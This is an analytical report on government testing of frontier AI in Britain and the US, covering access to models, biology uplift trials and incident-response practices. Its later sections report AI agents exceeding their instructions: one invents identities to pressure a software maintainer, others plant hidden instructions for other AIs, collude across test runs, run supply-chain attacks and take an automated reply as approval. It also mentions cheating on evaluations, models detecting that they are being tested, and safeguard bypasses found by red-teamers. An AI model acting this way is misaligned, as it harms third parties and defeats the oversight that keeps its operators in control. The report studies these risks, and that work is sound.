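Outsiders are hurt most by not knowing what happens after a test. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of weaknesses a company has fixed, which would help an attacker very little. That number could embarrass a company, though, and AISI depends on companies for access. Geoffrey Irving, its chief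 scientist, told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with them and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether AISI is withholding information for security reasons or to protect those relationships.

Parliament has had trouble getting information as well. The Business and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked in July 2026 to meet AISI and waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI then offered a date during a recess, when the members were unavailable, and the chair complained in a letter of 7 September.

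Burnham was more open with AISI's advice. On 30 November his office published a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable models.

### The limits of voluntary access

Developers choose whether to share a model with AISI, when to share it, and in what form. AISI wants a version without safeguards, permission to train it further, regular discussions with the developer's own testers, and enough time to test it. It estimates that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most thorough work, with outside experts and human volunteers, can take several weeks more. A company that shares a model ten days before launch therefore leaves time only for the quick tests.

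AISI's access to models has also been uneven. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley. AISI again lost access to some American models in 2026 but had regained it by October.

AISI also can't stop a release. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said on 16 June 2026 that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The member wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent such launches.

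A law like that would need a threshold. The Indian Express reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so banning the release of any model with a gap would ban them all. Somebody would have to decide how easy a bypass must be, and how much harm it must allow, before the state intervenes.

### The debate over a legal duty

Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later it still relied on voluntary testing, and MPs were losing patience. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's tests had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). The Grok case is weak evidence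 against voluntary testing, because AISI concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and might not have looked for these images even with better access.

Narayan defended the system at a hearing on 8 July, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), arguing that Britain should judge it by its results. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained models before release through a legal requirement. He said Britain was the only other country with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had won this access because AISI's staff were good enough to be useful to the companies. Switching to legal compulsion might put that access at risk, he argued, though he did not rule out a law later.

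Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that AISI's tests were incomplete. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had too little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop these models from being released. He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, so it also had to make its infrastructure more resilient.

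Narayan's case is strongest on the quality of access. A law could oblige a company to hand over a model, but forcing its engineers to explain how to get the best out of it would be much harder. The law would also do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. But his argument doesn't address what happens when AISI considers a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees. Good relations let AISI make its case, but the developer still decides. He also spoke only of the three companies that cooperate, so he didn't say what the government would do if a company refused.

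Campaigners and MPs wanted powers to settle such cases. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the committee that had questioned Narayan, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a regulator that could delay or ban a release, pause dangerous training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable.

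The committee would keep the regulator separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also opposes making AISI a regulator, arguing that it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. Separation might help preserve the frank conversations that Narayan values, but companies would still know that whatever they told AISI could end up as evidence for a ban.

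Any legal duty would also have to specify what counts as the model. The same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window and dangerous with a command line, stolen passwords and a large computing budget. If the law covered only the model by itself, testers might never see the version an attacker would build.

In the autumn the government moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Narayan said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", and the government began looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents, possibly through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the announcement contained no new regulatory powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers. On 30 November Burnham said that independent experts should oversee AI development.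 He hopes to achieve this through an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027.

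## Biology and chemistry: tests whose questions are dangerous

For its cyber tests, AISI could replace secret material with an invented company and ordinary software flaws. This substitution is harder in biology and chemistry, even though governments classify far less of the knowledge involved. Methods for growing and modifying microbes appear in journals, doctoral theses, suppliers' manuals and teaching videos. Most of this information is dual-use. It is also scattered, which gives some protection, because someone who wants to misuse it has to find the right papers, notice where they contradict each other and work out what they leave out.

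A good test designer finds and checks remedies that an attacker would otherwise find scattered across many papers. Suppose a designer writes 200 questions about failed laboratory cultures, each based on a different paper, and a virologist confirms the answers. Someone who steals the test gets 200 remedies, an expert's assurance that they work, and a good idea of which problems matter most.

The law gives test designers little help in deciding what to keep secret. No biological fact is "born secret" the way nuclear weapons data is. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination is sensitive enough, but only if the government owns or controls the collection. A university or company that compiles the same facts has to decide for itself what to withhold.

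### What each kind of test can show

Testers use question sets, expert red-teaming and trials with human volunteers. The three methods differ in what they measure and in what full publication would reveal.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What full publication could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | A model's knowledge and its problem-solving on paper | A checked list of hard problems with their solutions, which later models could also learn in training |
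| Expert red-teaming | What a skilled user can get out of a model, and how well its safeguards hold | Ways around the safeguards, and dangerous replies that an expert has confirmed |
| Trials with volunteers | Whether a model changes what people manage to do | Where beginners get stuck, and what kind of help gets them further |

Question sets are the easiest tests to repeat, because testers can put the same questions to every new model. Designers can make the questions less dangerous by asking about related but harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues did this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), and removed sensitive material before releasing the test publicly.

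Low scores on such tests used to be reassuring, since a model that knew less than the experts probably couldn't help anyone much. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. Models now beat experts on most of the biology question sets. These high scores are harder to interpret, and the tests can no longer rule out a risk by themselves.

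In expert red-teaming, a virologist or chemist attacks the model, as NNSA's specialists did with Claude. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares how long its testers took to find a general way around the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. But an expert knows which follow-up questions to ask and spots a wrong answer at once, so red-teaming is weak evidence of how well a beginner would do.

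The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested people without expertise, and reported that they were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet. AISI also uses its findings in its day-to-day work with counterparts abroad, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

### DualChem

CAISI's first jointly made question set, DualChem, is about chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for governments and businesses, released it in October 2026 under a research agreement with CAISI announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts put together 600 questions on topics including molecular design, synthesis and information management, and PhD-level reviewers checked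 them.

Earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse. DualChem's questions could come from either an honest chemist or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically answered about 50% correctly, and the best about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error for a single model's score is roughly plus or minus four percentage points, so the gap between the best models and the typical ones is larger than chance would explain.

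Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the team also wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Measuring that uplift requires comparing the models' scores with results for novices who had only a search engine.

Models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. This may be reasonable, because a model that refused every such question would be useless to working chemists. It is more worrying that Sehwag's team expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts' assessments. A developer could start work on both problems without seeing any of DualChem, by asking its own chemists to write and rate new questions.

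Scale published the test's size, broad subjects and overall results, but withheld the test data. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave the usual reason, that models learn questions they have already seen. He was concerned about the quality of the test rather than the danger of its contents, though keeping the questions private helps with both. He did not say who, if anyone, outside Scale and CAISI may see them.

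Under this arrangement, a private company with commercial ties to developers holds a government test. Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISI therefore has good reason to check who at Scale can read the questions, and whether any of those people also work on a developer's training data.

### From the question paper to the laboratory bench

Models help beginners answer biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet. Access to a model raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the success rates is about 3.5. On one set of long-form virology tasks, the model made no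 clear difference, and novices without it scored slightly higher.

Answering a question about a cell culture is very different from keeping the cells alive. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

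The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. Together the tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers chose materials that would not combine into anything dangerous, even if a volunteer completed every task. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

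Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The AI group did better on parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 6% of the time. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21.

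DNA assembly went less well, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

One explanation is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and that text conveys badly. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the volunteers' conversations and, according to Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that missing hand skills were not the only obstacle. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would remove the problem of bad advice without any change in the user, but the lack of practical skill might persist for longer.

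### Why the trial cannot rule out uplift

So few people finished the core sequence that the AI group would have been ahead if one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that finishers were rare because the chances of success on the individual tasks multiply. If each of three independent tasks had a 40% success rate, only 6.4% of people would complete all three. The chances also multiply across the 32 steps of AISI's cyber range.

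The organisers chose the size of the trial expecting much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. With the rates they actually got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed it nearly two times in three. A result of "no significant difference" from such a trial could still occur if AI had helped quite a lot.

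Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is better treated as an estimate to check in a future trial than as a test the AI models passed or failed.

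The work was easier than a real attempt would be because the volunteers had a stocked laboratory, did not have to obtain restricted materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But the trial may have missed some of what the models could do. The volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have been the quickest way to get help.

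The models tested are also old. The volunteers started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. No laboratory trial of similar size has yet appeared for 2026 models. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about what it could do for them now.

### Who paid, and who agreed to publication

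The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. A METR researcher helped lead it, and METR says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

The funders commented on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and authorised it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on that board, so an industry body took part in deciding whether to publish a study of its members' products.

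There is no sign that this affected the findings, and the researchers made manipulation difficult. They registered their main question and method before the volunteers started, fixed the detailed analysis before learning who was in which group, and published their code. A future board could avoid the awkwardness by letting people with no link to the funders decide whether to publish.

### Los Alamos and OpenAI

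Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, had planned this kind of experiment earlier. In July 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to study how people use AI in laboratory work. OpenAI had already tried a written exercise. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues asked 50 biologists and 50 students to answer questions about making a biological threat. Those using GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

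The new partners wanted to see whether GPT-4o, which could process images and speech, would help with physical lab work. For example, a beginner might point a phone at a dish of cells and ask aloud what had gone wrong. Experts and novices would carry out standard procedures, such as growing cells and inserting DNA into bacteria. Because the organisms and procedures were harmless, the partners could in principle publish far more than NNSA could about its nuclear tests of Claude.

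Little public work has followed. In late 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues published *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, a pilot in which Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience worked on a harmless bacterial experiment. Some used an AI reasoning model and others used only the internet. Hong and colleagues place it among the small or short studies that came before theirs. Such a pilot is mainly useful for learning how to run a larger trial. It did not test how much a model helps experts, which was the other half of the 2024 plan.

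That gap matters because a trained biologist who wants to do something new may gain more from AI than a beginner following a known procedure. METR warns that studies of experts doing original research will be much harder. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success at original research is harder to define, and the research itself may be dangerous. A weapons laboratory that employs biologists with security clearances is one of the few places that could attempt such a study, but it might then have to classify the results.

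### Rules for the next trials

CAISI is now trying to standardise these studies. NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (National Law Review, *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program*, 2026). The new term covers the same kind of system.

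A developer's trial from the same month shows why common rules would be useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test in which 20 people wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could be used as a weapon. Ten used Reflection's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a plan would need to work in a laboratory.

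One of the ten people in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total, and the other nine scored about ten points combined. Without that person, the comparison between the two models would have looked very different. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that the study involved no laboratory work. It says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

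The choice of comparison is a bigger problem than the small numbers. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available, and Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for that. But if Kimi K3 already gives novices a lot of help, Beam could give just as much and the trial would show no added risk. If every developer compared its new model only with the latest competitor, the total help available could rise year after year without any of these trials detecting it. A third group using only the internet would solve this.

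Laboratory trials also take months, while a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. The plan works best for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer can tighten safeguards on those models if a later trial reveals a danger, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

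METR wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Classifiers for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for the trial's result would start too late.

### How much to publish

Publishing the Active Site trial did some good. Outsiders can check the calculations and see that the headline result rests on nine people. According to METR, several specialists lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Researchers now have a measured success rate for beginners instead of a guess. Developers benefit too, because safeguards based on exaggerated fears would block many legitimate biologists.

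Those benefits came from the design, the numbers in each group, the success rates and the uncertainty, so no one had to publish a recipe. The case for withholding is much stronger for questions, answer keys and transcripts. If CAISI released DualChem's questions with their answers, they would soon end up in the text that developers collect for training, and future models would learn from them the chemistry that the test was meant to detect. A government also can't retrieve a test once people have copied it, though it can always publish more later.

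Withholding the questions prevents outsiders from judging their quality. Some questions may have wrong answers, or be so easy that a high score means nothing. Scale's reviewers checked DualChem, but they were not independent of its developers. CAISI could ask chemists from a university or an allied government to check a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the share in which they found errors.

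The SecureBio and RAND analysis shows that this kind of limited sharing can work. A small group of specialists read the volunteers' conversations and found that bad advice from the models had been part of the problem, which the success rates alone could not have shown. Reflection could similarly have outside virologists mark its 20 plans again, then publish only the scores.

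## Autonomous action: testing agents that exceed their instructions

Virologists who test a model have to guard their questions and answers, but testers of autonomous action have less to keep secret, because a record of an AI agent exceeding its instructions would rarely help anyone make a weapon. These testers have more trouble getting the records, since most frontier agents run on developers' own computers.

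Testers look for agents that could keep themselves running or copy themselves to other machines without human help. They also look for agents that take harmful steps nobody asked for while doing an ordinary job. Either behavior could contribute to loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

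### Why ability and inclination need different tests

Testers find out whether an agent can copy itself by telling it to. They give it good tools and many attempts, and remove anything that might make it refuse. A single success proves that the agent can copy itself.

Ordering an agent to copy itself doesn't test whether it is inclined to do so, because the agent would only be following instructions. To test inclination, testers have to set an ordinary task, leave a harmful shortcut open and count how often the agent takes it. The count depends on how they word the task, how hard it is and whether the agent can tell that it is being tested. An agent that behaves well in 50 runs may still misbehave when the task changes.

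Misuse by malicious users and unauthorised action by the model also need different remedies. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI treats them as separate routes to severe harm. Vetting customers reduces misuse, but it does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions inside the developer's own network.

### The skills an agent would need to copy itself

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills needed for self-replication separately, using RepliBench, a benchmark it released in spring 2025. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine and keeping that copy running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success on such skills in controlled settings had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

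An agent would need all the skills in sequence to copy itself, so a 60% average doesn't mean it would succeed 60% of the time. Agents with that average could still fail nearly every time at one of the steps. A controlled setting also leaves out much of the resistance an agent would meet outside, such as a cloud company that closes suspicious accounts. The rise is good evidence that agents are acquiring the skills quickly, but it is no evidence that they would use them without being asked.

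### The runs of July 2026

AISI's clearest evidence about whether agents are inclined to exceed their instructions came from a test meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened.

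On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Colleagues found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's staff then reviewed the transcripts and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all since 25 July.

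In the most serious incident, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to strangers and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

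| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could use, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the nine runs can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence about Mythos 5. If the runs had been independent, chance would have produced a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time.

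The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of five would have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

### Who was at fault

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the responsibility on the testers, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The security technologist Bruce Schneier focused more on how the agents behaved. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

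AISI's own account supports both views. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. A human security tester with the same vague brief would be expected to know not to deceive strangers.

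The AI Security Institute also had some warning. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and admitted that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

The agents acted on the live internet and tried to deceive real people, so an unconvincing simulation can't explain their actions. It is still unclear whether the agents believed the people were real, and AISI described its early evidence on this as mixed. Because the classifiers were off, the runs can't show how far an ordinary customer's agent would get before a filter stopped it. They show that agents can behave this way without being told to, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

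AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI later ran its hardest network simulation without internet access, although another set-up error gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended.

### Testing the same failure in a simulation

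In September AISI published a test that drew on earlier incidents. AISI placed OpenAI models in a simulated environment, with the cyber classifiers again off, and watched for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra, still unreleased when tested, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

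If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol three. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

AISI also used the test to check whether the July result occurred only because nobody had told the agents where to stop. When the instructions explicitly limited the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator who relies on agents to ask first would need a person to answer them.

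Simulation makes repeated runs safe, but the model may notice that it is in one, and AISI calls this uncertainty the main limitation of its results. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it expects somebody to be watching, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

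OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. In Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It also reports that, in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive actions or get round controls.

Both findings could be right, because a model can behave better on most jobs and worse on a difficult one that rewards an attack. OpenAI tested a broad range of ordinary work, while AISI looked for one kind of failure that had already happened. OpenAI's results are more relevant to a company deciding whether to let an agent sort its email, and AISI's to anyone who gives an agent a hard security task and leaves it alone for hours.

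Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described the outside findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement, so readers of the announcement would not have learned of this disagreement. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them.

AISI rebuilds past incidents to check whether a new model repeats them, but this method may miss kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls finding those failures an urgent and open technical question.

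### Where the evidence is

AISI could publish its account of the July incident within a week of discovering it because the agents' actions revealed no state secrets. A tester studying such actions mainly needs the transcripts, the agents' reasoning and the network logs, which usually belong to a developer or to an outside company that runs tests for the developer.

Anthropic searched its records after Claude models got into outside systems during cyber evaluations. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they were offline. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the search without the transcripts.

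Independent testers supply some of the missing evidence. On the day AISI disclosed its incident, another testing organisation reported further cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI, the government body that had caused the incident, also asked METR for an outside review of it.

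Developers, victims and independent testers revealed most of the known incidents of 2026. The dates below come from eWEEK, Help Net Security, AISI and TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

| Agents | Whom or what they reached | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Three companies, in May | Google took about four months to confirm it |
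| An OpenAI agent | Australia's Medicare statistics portal, in June | OpenAI told Australia after 84 days |
| OpenAI agents | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach; OpenAI gave its account on 21 July |
| An Anthropic model | Philadelphia police, who received an invented tip on 18 July | The tip went undetected for 72 days |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's tests | An open-source project and several people, 25–28 July | AISI published its account on 4 August |
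| A Meta model | An outside online service | Meta disclosed it on 6 August |

TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The author's own tally is over 80. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as one case. AISI's 19 actions in 10 runs, for example, could be counted as 19 cases or 10.

The Medicare breach shows how much a government can depend on a developer's disclosure. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then confirmed the breach. Those 84 days include any time before OpenAI knew about the breach.

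Australian officials could investigate the breach without secret knowledge of AI, but only once they knew about it. Until then, they could not ask OpenAI for the agent's transcript and use it to check which files the agent had opened. Organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. If the portal did the same, investigators would have had six days left to save its record of the breach.

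### The October practices

On 16 October 2026 CAISI, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents during training and evaluation. An industry consortium commented on the practices, and the agencies also drew on CAISI's experience testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

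The practices cover what the agencies call a control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on a task or its means of human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so the July runs seem to qualify even though AISI never expressly told the agents to leave strangers alone. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the practices in five stages.

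| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready. | Allow agents to reach only approved network addresses |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down the activity. | Pause similar agents as well as the one at fault |
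| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Tell affected parties. 9. Tell the government. 10. Tell the public. | Share timelines and transcripts with the victim's security staff |

The agencies want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target. They also want developers to share lessons with the companies that supply their tests and infrastructure, and to report throughout an incident, not only at the end.

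Developers report to government in a set order. They first meet their legal duties, such as reporting a cyberattack to CISA or the police. They then voluntarily tell CAISI and NSA about the incident or near-miss, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want details made public "as early as feasible" where appropriate.

If these practices had existed in June, OpenAI would have had clear advice to tell the owner of the Medicare portal, but no deadline for doing so. A firmer proposal, in a US Senate bill, would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. That is far shorter than 84 days, but the value of any deadline depends on when it starts. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip, so it could not have met a 72-hour deadline that started when the tip was sent.

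The advice on evidence partly addresses that problem. Developers should keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and preserve model weights where an investigation needs them. They should have humans verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Anthropic's search relied on Claude to review Claude's transcripts, so a second search with another company's model would be a useful check.

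Under this definition, if an agent obeys hidden instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions do not by themselves count as a control incident. This separates ordinary hacking from an agent's own departures from its task. But it leaves a gap, because the owner of a damaged system needs the same warning in either case, and investigators may not know at first which occurred.

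TechRadar also criticises the agencies for writing mainly for organisations that train or test agents, when the victims were doing neither. The victims have evidence that a developer lacks, because their logs record what the agent did to their systems.

Lawyers may limit what developers share even where no state secret is involved. National Law Review notes that the agencies do not discuss legal privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers out of court. It advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A developer that followed this advice could still tell a victim which files an agent opened, but it would have a reason to say less about why its controls failed, which is what CAISI and other developers would most want to know.

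MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its main incident guidance and to examine how organisations should share technical evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the workshop behind those plans called for stronger contract terms on notifying customers and partners. A contract could set the deadline that the October practices lack, but it would have helped Australia only if the portal's owner already had a contract with OpenAI.

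## Joint testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

In 2025 CAISI and AISI used their early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to attack the two companies' safeguards, and they reported the weaknesses they found directly to the engineers who could fix them. The agencies and companies shared information more freely than in any other case of government testing described so far.

### What the companies handed over

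The government teams could see much of how the safeguards worked, whereas an outside attacker has to guess why some prompts fail. The table draws on OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September. The OpenAI column covers AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse.

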